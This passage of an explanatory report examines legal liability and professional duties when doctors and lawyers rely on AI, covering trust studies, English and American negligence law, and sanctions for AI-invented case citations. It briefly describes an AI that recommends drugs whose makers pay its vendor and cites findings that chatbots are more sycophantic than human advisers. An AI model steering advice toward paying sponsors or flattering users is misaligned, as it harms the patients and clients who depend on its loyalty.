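A system can also score well on accuracy while serving interests other than the patient's or client's. Suppose three drugs work equally well for a condition, and an AI system always recommends the one whose maker pays the system's vendor. Its recommendations are never medically wrong, but patients may pay more than they need to. Doctors and lawyers owe a duty of loyalty, which requires them to deal openly with such conflicts.

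Confidentiality is easier to secure by other means, since contracts and data-protection law can bind a vendor to keep information private. Loyalty is harder to write into a contract, partly because clients may mistake agreeableness for it. A loyal lawyer sometimes has to tell a client to drop a case, and the client may not enjoy hearing it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, more trustworthy and more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree) than the human advisers. Their donations did not differ with the source of advice.

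The remaining reason for keeping professionals in charge, and one they often give, is their judgement in unusual cases, but the evidence for it is limited. In the Polish consultations, the physicians found the main diagnosis in 64% of the simplest cases but only 37% of the most complex ones, while Doctorina stayed at around 80%. The most complex group had only 15 cases, so the gap may not widen with difficulty, but nothing in the results suggests that doctors do better than Doctorina when cases get hard.

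Clinicians seem to have more of an advantage in fitting a plan to a patient's circumstances. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary-care physicians followed guideline recommendations more closely after seeing an AI system's suggestions, reaching 70% adherence, but they often used only some of the suggestions. An AI system can easily list every possible test and referral, whereas a doctor has to spread tests over several visits and avoid those unlikely to help. The paper cites earlier research in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than a conversational AI's.

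AI systems may become more accurate, but a responsible entity would still have the authority to depart from the usual answer on a client's behalf and would be accountable for the result. For example, a doctor may agree with a frail 90-year-old patient that an operation the guidelines recommend is not worth the recovery. An AI system could suggest the same thing and be right, but if the family later asks why there was no operation, someone has to be able to say that they made the decision and defend it.

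### Experiments on who loses trust

People who receive AI-assisted advice also seem to judge the human adviser more readily than the AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi et al., 2026), 157 online participants played students planning their courses with an academic adviser. Some advisers worked without AI, some asked an AI assistant to check the plan, and some had an assistant that monitored the session automatically. In half of the sessions, the adviser at first missed that the student had picked an invalid course. The AI assistant, or the adviser's rule book where there was no AI, then revealed the mistake. Every student ended up with a correct schedule.

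Participants rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence, gave an overall trust score from 1 to 100 and said how likely they were to use the adviser again. Those who worked with an AI assistant also rated the assistant and the pair together. The adviser's mistake lowered every rating of the adviser. In sessions without AI, average overall trust fell from 85 to 64. Across all sessions, the mistake accounted for about 12% of the variation in overall trust and 15% of the variation in willingness to use the adviser again.

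Trust in the AI assistant did not change significantly after it caught the mistake. Ratings of the adviser and assistant as a pair fell on two of three measures. Trust in the adviser appeared to fall less when AI was involved, but the difference could have been due to chance. The experiment could detect medium-sized effects of this kind but might have missed small ones. Among participants who saw an AI assistant, a Bayesian analysis provided moderate evidence that it made no difference whether the adviser asked for help or the assistant stepped in automatically.

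Course planning is a low-stakes task, so Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which 166 people watched a video and imagined being the patient. A technician scanned a leg for a blood clot without AI, with an AI system to consult, or with one that monitored the scan throughout. In half of the videos the technician made and corrected two errors, and the final scan was always satisfactory. Across the two experiments combined, errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. Overall trust dropped from 79 to 68, and willingness to return dropped from 5.6 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the AI again did not change significantly, and the declines for the human and AI together were small and not significant.

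In the medical setting, participants rated the technician's expertise higher when the AI monitored the scan automatically (5.7 out of 7) than when the technician asked for its help (5.0) or had no AI (4.6). After a flawless scan, they were also much more willing to return to the technician with automatic monitoring, though the researchers treat that result as exploratory. A few participants wrote that a technician who consulted the AI seemed unsure or inexperienced, while others thought consulting it was conscientious.

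These results are consistent with the idea that clients hold the person in front of them to account, but do not establish it. The AI never made a mistake in either experiment, so participants had no reason to lose trust in it, and the researchers did not ask directly who was responsible. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured this in an experiment about people who had followed advice to act selfishly or generously. Participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI system, averaging about 38 against 36 for selfish advice. If this difference holds in professional work, a doctor who follows bad advice from an AI system will find it a little harder to shift the blame than one who follows bad advice from a colleague.

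### What people want from an AI system before they trust it

Ploug, Jørgensen and Holm (2026), in *Drivers of trust in AI across the domains of finance, law, and healthcare*, studied how much a responsible professional matters to the public compared with accuracy. They surveyed three representative samples of about 300 Danish adults each. One group considered a loan for a house, another a judgement of guilt in an assault case, and the third a skin cancer diagnosis in primary care. Respondents repeatedly chose which of three AI systems they would trust most. The systems differed on six attributes, including precision and whether a professional was responsible for the final decision. This method, called a conjoint study, shows what people will give up to get something else.

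Professional responsibility for the final decision mattered most for the loan and the assault case, while precision mattered most for the cancer diagnosis. Patients may therefore find the argument from accuracy more persuasive than defendants or borrowers do. The cancer result differs from that of an earlier Danish survey on healthcare alone. *Population preferences for performance and explainability* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) found that people cared most that physicians remained ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, followed by whether the AI's advice was explainable and whether anyone had tested it for discrimination. The public may have come to value accuracy more in the five years between the surveys, or the surveys' different questions may explain the change.

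Patients with direct experience of medical AI still bring up responsibility. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports interviews with men whose hospital used AI to help diagnose prostate cancer. These patients largely trusted the AI because they trusted the people using it. The paper identified three themes behind their trust in the technology: accountable healthcare professionals, trust in professional expertise, and good earlier experiences with healthcare staff.

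The 2026 survey also found that, for all three decisions, the absence of a valued feature reduced trust more than its presence increased it. A bank that replaced its loan officers with a more precise system and left nobody responsible for the decisions might therefore lose more trust than it gained from the extra precision.

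## How does liability reach a practice that uses AI?

The Canadian tribunal needed no special law on AI to hold Air Canada liable for its chatbot's advice, and lawyers expect courts to treat clinics and law firms similarly. A client can claim that the practice broke a contract, that one of its staff was negligent, that the practice itself was negligent, or that it had a duty it could not delegate. Each claim needs different proof, so a practice that defeats one can still lose on another.

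The fullest guide to the English position is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce released on 7 July 2026. It sets out how existing law applies to unintended harm from AI. Few such cases have reached the courts, as 4 Pump Court notes in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that they will find it persuasive. Courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who sat on the taskforce's expert group.

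### Contract with the client

A client who has a contract with the practice can start with a claim under that contract. English law treats a consumer's contract for services as including a promise to use reasonable care and skill. A law firm makes that promise whether it gives a research task to an AI product or a trainee.

Some practices promise more in their contracts. If a firm's engagement letter says that a solicitor will review every document, the firm breaks the contract if no solicitor does, however good its software is. A practice can also use the contract to limit what it owes, but English law does not let it exclude liability for death or personal injury resulting from negligence.

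Contract matters less in medicine. National Health Service patients have no contract to sue on, and American courts usually treat a complaint about poor care as malpractice, a form of negligence, unless the doctor expressly promised a result.

### Negligence by the professional

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. A professional's duty to a client is seldom in doubt. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of a radiologist, who owes the patient the same duty whether or not they use AI to read a scan.

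English courts judge a doctor's care by the test set in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). In that case, a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy because staff gave him no muscle relaxant and did not restrain him. The hospital won because responsible doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was right. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a judge can reject a body of professional opinion that has no logical basis.

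Courts may defer less to professional opinion when the doctor only had to read data correctly. Outer Temple Chambers points to *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), in which the judge distinguished decisions about treatment from "pure diagnosis", where there are no risks and benefits to weigh. A doctor who adopts an AI system's misreading of a slide might therefore get little help from other doctors who say they would have made the same mistake.

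American malpractice law sets a similar standard based on the doctor's own specialty, as Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for an American surgeons' society. The rules vary by state.

### Negligent use of AI

According to the taskforce, negligent use of AI by a professional can include choosing a tool without due diligence, failing to understand it, entering confidential information into an insecure system and passing on its output without review. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) also cites the taskforce's example of a lawyer who uses AI to assess a claim's prospects without telling the client. Doing so is likely to be a breach of duty, but telling the client would not excuse careless work.

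A doctor is not negligent just because the AI system was wrong. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) imagines a clinician who stops investigating because a diagnostic tool has not flagged a brain tumour. Relying on the tool would normally be reasonable if the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had recommended it. The clinician's defence weakens if the tool was not designed for this kind of patient or if other test results contradicted it. Berz thinks the clinician may have to investigate further if the consequences could be grave and the tool gives no discernible reason for its answer.

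Hashimoto and colleagues report that American courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information themselves. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims in Britain, fears that doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI errors, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

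### Negligent failure to use AI

The taskforce treats AI like any other tool, so a professional may also be liable in negligence for not using it where a competent colleague would have. Its examples include a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours, and a solicitor in a large commercial case who never advises the client to consider AI for reviewing huge volumes of documents. A&O Shearman replies that choosing between suitable tools is normally a matter for the professional's judgement, and that liability seems likely only where the choice could make a major difference.

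Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require doctors to use AI systems that were demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Berz disagrees, arguing that a doctor can in principle be liable for not using a better system, but that a better average score does not create a duty to use it or to follow its advice.

She gives several reasons. A system may do worse on a hospital's own patients than it did in testing, and its makers seldom give doctors enough information to judge whether it will. Good average results can also hide worse ones for minorities or people with rare conditions. And a system that beats the average doctor may not beat the doctor in question, so a claimant would have to show that this doctor's use of it would have made a decisive difference for this patient.

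Berz would accept a duty to use a tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and its makers have disclosed enough about its purpose, data and limits. Doctors would then be expected to use it unless they could give a good reason not to, such as a patient unlike those the tool was built for or evidence of bias in its training data. General unease would not be enough. She would accept a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if the doctor could also understand, in clinical terms, why the system made it.

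Berz's comparison with the individual doctor is the least convincing part of this argument. The standard of care is objective, so a radiologist's incompetence is no defense. Whether the system would have outperformed this particular doctor seems more relevant to causation, because the claimant must show that using it would have prevented the harm. Berz is more persuasive when she says that doctors need good grounds to trust a system before the law can blame them for ignoring it.

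The taskforce does not base a duty on accuracy alone either, since it looks to what competent professionals do. The two approaches could still differ on a tool with excellent evidence but no official endorsement. Under *Bolitho*, a judge might find it illogical not to use such a tool, whereas Berz would generally want the endorsement first, or at least settled professional acceptance. Her article also does not cover generative AI, so her conditions do not apply directly to the chatbots that many doctors now consult.

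In the United States, a claim like this would usually depend on what the specialty already does. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington State Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although their profession did not routinely test patients that young. Few courts have followed it.

Individual doctors also cannot use a system that their employer has not bought. Berz notes that the National Health Service identifies 29 compliance steps for adopting AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary. A claim about failure to use AI may therefore be better directed at the hospital.

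### Proving that the error caused the harm

Negligence leads to damages only if it caused the harm. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the negligence (the "but for" test). The claimant has to prove on the balance of probabilities, or more likely than not, that it would not have. This can be difficult if the claimant says a doctor used AI badly, because someone then has to work out what the system would have produced if the doctor had used it carefully. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it, and why they agreed with its answer.

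Missing records can weaken a defendant's case. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels at work, and the court took a generous view of the worker's evidence about the noise. The taskforce thinks judges could do the same if somebody ought to have logged an AI system's inputs but did not, though they might not if nobody had a duty to keep the record. The European Union's AI Act will strengthen such claims by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Experts can also fill gaps by rerunning a system with different inputs.

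English law relaxes the "but for" test in some cases. One exception is material contribution to damage, which the taskforce says could apply to AI. Its example is two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, which negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. The need for the exception is clearer with three plants. Suppose each releases 50 units of pollution, and fish die when the total exceeds 90. Removing any one plant's waste would still leave 100 units, enough to kill the fish, so nobody would be liable under a strict "but for" test. Under material contribution, each plant is liable because its waste was a real part of what killed the fish.

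Another exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not determine whose fibres had caused their cancer. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that the opacity of AI might lead courts to reason similarly, but A&O Shearman points out that courts have not applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury.

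A developer might also argue that the AI system's own decision broke the chain of causation. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) warned that accepting this would leave injured people without redress. The taskforce compares an autonomous system to a child, whose choices do not usually break the chain between a careless adult and the harm. That comparison helps claimants, but a developer could still escape liability for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

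### Employers answer for staff, but not for software

Vicarious liability makes one person, usually an employer, liable for someone else's wrong. It requires a wrongdoer who could be personally liable. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be that wrongdoer, however much its work resembles an employee's.

The practice is liable if an employee uses the system negligently. A hospital is vicariously liable for a radiologist who approves an obviously wrong AI reading, and a law firm for a paralegal who pastes a client's secrets into a public chatbot. Staff can misuse AI even at well-resourced firms. New Law Journal reports that *Cork v Smith*, a High Court judgment in May 2026, concerned AI misuse at a large multinational law firm that had recently invested in AI training. However, sanctions for misleading a court are separate from a client's claim.

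Both countries limit vicarious liability for independent contractors. Many doctors in American hospitals are not employees, but courts in many states still hold the hospital liable if patients reasonably believed that the doctor worked for it.

### Why a hospital may be liable without fault of its own

A hospital with a non-delegable duty can get outside help with the work but remains liable if the helper does it negligently. The leading English case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors. The Supreme Court held that the council had a non-delegable duty to her. Such duties protect patients and pupils because they are vulnerable, are in the defendant's care, and have no control over whom it brings in.

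The taskforce applies this reasoning to an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust took on. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe. The trust, unlike the patient, chose the developer, and can seek a contribution from it afterwards.

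Under the *Woodland* duty, a trust can be liable without fault of its own, but someone must still have been at fault. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the duty as making an organisation liable for its contractor's negligence. If the developer built and tested the tool carefully and it still missed a tumour, the trust could argue that nobody was negligent and so nobody is liable.

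The trust might also argue that a software supplier is not like a swimming teacher, because it never has the patient in its care. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that a hospital was not liable for the negligence of an independent laboratory that processed a sample for it. But the sample came from Jordan, and the hospital was not treating the mother. A trust that uses AI to diagnose its own patient is in a weaker position than that hospital. The taskforce's conclusion is therefore plausible, but the courts have not yet tested it.

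Smaller practices can also owe patients a non-delegable duty. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held the owner of a dental practice liable for treatment by self-employed dentists because he owed the patient that duty. In the United States, only a few state courts have imposed a non-delegable duty on hospitals for emergency care. Claims against most hospitals rest on employment, on the patient's reasonable belief that the clinician worked for the hospital, or on the hospital's own negligence.

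### The practice's own mistakes

A practice can be negligent even if every professional in it behaved reasonably, because it may have been careless in deciding whether to buy the AI system, which patients or clients to use it for, or what training to give. Mandagere reports that courts will often look at which AI the defendant tested and deployed, whether it took reasonable steps to select the model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all.

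Hashimoto and colleagues think an American hospital could be negligent if it used an unverified system, skipped updates or kept a system that performed badly. They warn that separate departments often buy their own technology, leaving nobody with a view of the whole organisation. A tool can then get gradually worse without anyone noticing until it injures a patient.

American courts have recognised hospitals' own duties since at least *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). In that case, a college football player lost a leg after poor treatment of a fracture, and Illinois's highest court upheld a verdict against the hospital partly because it had not properly supervised his care. Pennsylvania's highest court later held that hospitals must use reasonable care in maintaining equipment, choosing doctors, overseeing care and adopting rules. These precedents let a patient sue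 the hospital directly when the doctor was an independent contractor. In England, Kennedys' *The NHS, healthtech and legal risk* reports that patients are already suing NHS trusts over alleged AI failures.

### A $400,000 dosing error

Suppose four American doctors own a clinic, a professional corporation that employs them all. It subscribes to a grounded AI product that answers questions about drugs and cites clinical guidelines. One of the doctors asks the product for the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys. The product gives the dose from a guideline that the publisher replaced a year ago with one recommending a lower dose. The doctor prescribes the old dose without opening the citation, which leads to a page marked "superseded". The patient has a brain bleed, and the medical bills, lost wages and other harm come to $400,000.

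The prescribing doctor is the obvious defendant, having owed a duty of care. Experts would probably testify that a competent doctor would have checked the dose, which is critical information for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The doctor could hardly argue that the error was unforeseeable, because retrieving outdated guidelines is a known weakness of such products, as Hashimoto and colleagues warn.

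Causation may be harder to prove, because some patients bleed even on the correct dose. Suppose 6 in 100 patients like this one bleed on the old dose and 2 in 100 on the new one. The extra dose accounts for four of every six bleeds, so there is a 67% chance that it caused this one. Because that is more likely than not, the patient can recover the full $400,000. If 4 in 100 bled on the new dose, the chance would be only 33%, and an ordinary negligence claim would probably fail. On figures like these, the claim succeeds only if the error more than doubled the risk. Berz notes that English judges have considered a "doubling of the risk" test but are reluctant to rely on statistics alone, so a blood test showing too much of the drug would strengthen the case.

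If the claim against the doctor succeeds, the clinic is vicariously liable for the same $400,000, though the patient can collect it only once. The other three doctors would not normally be personally liable just because they own shares in the clinic. They could be liable if the clinic were an ordinary partnership, and any of them who had chosen the product carelessly could be liable for that choice. The patient does not need to rely on material contribution to prove causation, because the bleed probably would not have happened if either the vendor had updated the guideline or the doctor had checked it.

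Different facts would change who is liable:

| Who was careless | Prescribing doctor | The clinic in most American states | A similar private clinic in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor, who ignored a visible warning | Liable | Vicariously liable | Vicariously liable |
| The clinic, which ignored the vendor's notice that the guidelines were out of date | Probably not liable | Probably liable for its own negligence | Liable for its own negligence |
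| Only the vendor, which failed to load the new guideline | Not liable | Probably not liable | Possibly liable under a non-delegable duty |
| Nobody | Not liable | Not liable | Probably not liable |

In the second row, the product showed the old guideline as current and the doctor had no reason to doubt it. The vendor had emailed the clinic about the problem, but the clinic had not assigned anyone to read such emails. Some American courts have declined to apply the hospital cases to doctors' offices, but the patient could still argue that whoever managed the product for the clinic was negligent.

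In the third row, the English patient could recover damages from the clinic, while the American patient would probably have to sue the vendor. Whenever the clinic pays, it may be able to get some of the money back from the vendor, depending on its contract and product law.

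## What must lawyers answer for when AI does the drafting?

A lawyer who files a brief containing invented cases can be fined even if the client wins and nobody loses money, whereas the patient with the $400,000 injury had to prove that someone's error caused it. Lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their clients, and judges can enforce those duties without waiting for anyone to sue. Courts have therefore ruled on lawyers' AI errors far more often than on doctors'.

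### The baseline in Opinion 512

The usual starting point in the United States is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024. It is advisory because each state makes its own rules, but most states base theirs on the association's model. The opinion explains what lawyers' existing duties require when they use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content, and adds no new duties.

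Competence requires a lawyer to understand reasonably well what a tool can and cannot do, and to check its output. According to the opinion, as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". For example, a lawyer who wants AI summaries of a large batch of contracts can test the tool on a smaller set first. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer need not read every remaining contract.

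The duty of confidentiality requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Public chatbots are an obvious danger. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, including two covered by a protective order.

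The duty of candour forbids lawyers to make false statements to a court and requires them to correct any they have made. Supervision extends these duties to colleagues' work, so a firm's managers must set clear policies on AI and senior lawyers must make sure staff follow them. Under the opinion, if AI cuts a ten-hour drafting job to two hours, including checking, a lawyer who charges by the hour can bill for only two.

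State bars have mostly reached similar conclusions under their own rules, as Texas did in Opinion 705 and Oregon in Opinion 2025-205, both issued in 2025.

### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. A lawyer who presents a filing to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A lawyer who cites cases without looking them up does not satisfy the rule, even if they honestly believe the cases are real. A judge who finds a violation can sanction the lawyer, the firm or the client, but only as far as necessary to deter a repeat.

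Many state courts have similar rules. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware judge held that lawyers cannot delegate their duties of candour and reasonable inquiry. A lawyer cannot meet them by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

Since 2025, courts have added reminders, checklists and some new paperwork. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps lawyers and people representing themselves fully responsible for their filings, whatever tools they used. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, applies Rule 11 equally to both groups. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules requiring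 filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

Some federal judges go further and require a certificate naming every AI tool used. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a circuit-wide certification rule but decided against it. A certificate adds little to what lawyers already promise by signing a filing, though it may prompt a hurried lawyer to check the filing.

### Mata and Ayinde

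The best-known example of AI-invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawsuit by an airline passenger over a knee injury. His lawyer researched a brief with ChatGPT, which made up several court decisions, and a colleague signed the brief without checking them. When the airline's lawyers could not find the cases and the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented.

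Because the judge had raised the issue himself, he required bad faith, not just carelessness. He found it in the lawyers' "acts of conscious avoidance" and their misleading statements to the court. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, and indicated that he would have seen the case differently if they had admitted the problem promptly.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales dealt together with two cases in which lawyers had cited cases that did not exist. In the first, a junior barrister had cited five such cases on behalf of a homeless man who was challenging a council. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre instructing her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a solicitor had filed material in a claim for about £89 million with 45 citations, 18 of them to non-existent cases. The solicitor had relied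 on research the client had done with AI tools.

England has no equivalent of Rule 11, but its courts can make lawyers pay costs they have wasted, admonish them publicly, refer them to their regulators or start proceedings for contempt of court. The High Court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but chose not to pursue it, partly because she was so junior. The judges also warned managing partners and heads of chambers (the offices that barristers share) that future hearings would examine whether they had taken practical steps to prevent such errors.

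A later English case shows why supervision matters. The law firm Clarkslegal describes a junior associate who relied on a court rule that AI had invented. When the court questioned the rule, the associate's firm used AI again to explain it away. The senior associate and partner had not known that AI was involved, but neither had checked the text of the rule, even though the AI tool had prompted them to do so. The judge publicly admonished the firm's lawyers but decided against contempt proceedings for the junior associate. The firm had already reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

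### How often this happens

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the most widely cited list of court decisions about AI-invented material. The list had 712 entries in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

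The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. The recent figures may still rise, since courts can take months to rule on a bad filing. Errors overall may not be falling even if invented cases are, because a lawyer can also cite a real case for something it never decided.

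In October 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the list, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. ChatGPT is the tool identified most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries involve products sold specifically to lawyers. The list cannot provide an error rate because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors, or contained errors that nobody noticed.

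The numbers are smaller in Britain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected or confirmed cases by October. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

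Prosecutors make these mistakes too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. A lawyer can therefore file AI's work without deliberately opening an AI product.

### From no penalty to $110,000

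Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 American lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000. About one entry in five records a professional sanction. The figures include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees, and many entries record only a warning.

Lawyers who quickly admit to AI errors can reduce their penalty, but they may still face an inquiry. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2026) ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not sanction him after he told the court himself that his use of AI had put errors in a joint brief. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them for six months from practising before it. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they corrected their filing.

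Some penalties affect the case itself, so clients can lose a claim because their lawyer did not read a cited case. In New York, a judge who had already imposed case-ending sanctions over a lawyer's filings ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who found the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

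The largest American figure in Vaquill's count is $110,204.38, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The lawyers filed invented citations and quotations in three briefs, then deleted the fake cases but left the legal statements that relied on them. The court called this a cover-up. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) notes that the court sanctioned the client as well as the lawyers, and describes both the conduct and the penalties as extreme.

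Fines do not always change behaviour. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited a made-up case after a court had already sanctioned him for doing so. He had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions by the time he asked for leniency.

### Three lawyers in breach, two fined

Litigation teams often include lawyers from several firms. A lawyer from another state usually needs permission to appear in a federal court and often has to work with a lawyer already admitted there. This lawyer, called local counsel, may do little more than review and file the papers.

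In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge fined two of them $3,000 each but did not fine local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

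The judge treated breach and punishment separately. Receiving the brief late did not excuse local counsel from the duty to check it, presumably because a lawyer who has no time to check a brief can refuse to file it. But the late receipt and counsel's willingness to take responsibility seem to have affected the penalty. A finding of breach can matter even without a fine, since courts and regulators often ask lawyers about past misconduct.

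Other courts have been less forgiving to local counsel. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent case with six lawyers on record for the plaintiff, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) set sanctions in proportion to each lawyer's role. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that two lawyers from the lead firm paid $3,000 each, local counsel paid $1,000, and a third lawyer from the lead firm avoided sanctions. The judge also ordered a lawyer from another firm to report himself to the disciplinary authorities wherever he is licensed.

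This approach resembles the individual judgement Bovens preferred, in which each person answers for their own contribution. It is fair to lawyers, but it may tempt each of them to leave the checking to someone else. Finding every signer in breach and then varying the penalty reduces that temptation.

### When the firm answers too

Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees, except in exceptional circumstances. The firm in *Mata* shared the fine. In 2026, a New York court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm over fabricated citations (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*). An Alabama bankruptcy judge, however, reprimanded a former Gordon Rees lawyer but declined to sanction the firm (Krebs, 2025, *Ex-Gordon Rees Atty Reprimanded For Mistakes Blamed On AI*).

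*Leiske v. Kidd* gives the clearest explanation of when a firm can escape responsibility. Richard Rollo, a partner at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, used an AI search tool to revise a brief. He left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. When the other side pointed out invented quotations, he filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

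The judge ordered Rollo and the firm to explain themselves, asking Rollo who had entered the prompts and who had checked the results, and the firm about its AI policies and training. According to Brinsa, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. The judge accepted these safeguards as exceptional circumstances and excused the firm, but ordered Rollo, whose clients had already won the underlying dispute, to pay $2,500 himself.

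The ruling gives firms a reason to write policies and train people before something goes wrong, though in this case the training did not stop the person who led it from filing the brief. Such safeguards will soon be ordinary at large firms, and if judges keep treating them as exceptional, joint responsibility could shrink to cover only careless firms. A firm excused under Rule 11 could still face a client's negligence claim.

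### Mazur and the work of unauthorised staff

The sanctions cases concern lawyers who failed to check. English courts have also had to decide how much litigation work a lawyer can hand over. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people can carry on "the conduct of litigation", which covers formal steps such as starting a claim. Doing so without authorisation is a crime.

*Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* began as a law firm's claim against clients for unpaid fees. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, issued the claim. An employee without a practising certificate signed the particulars, the document setting out the case, and the clients objected that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

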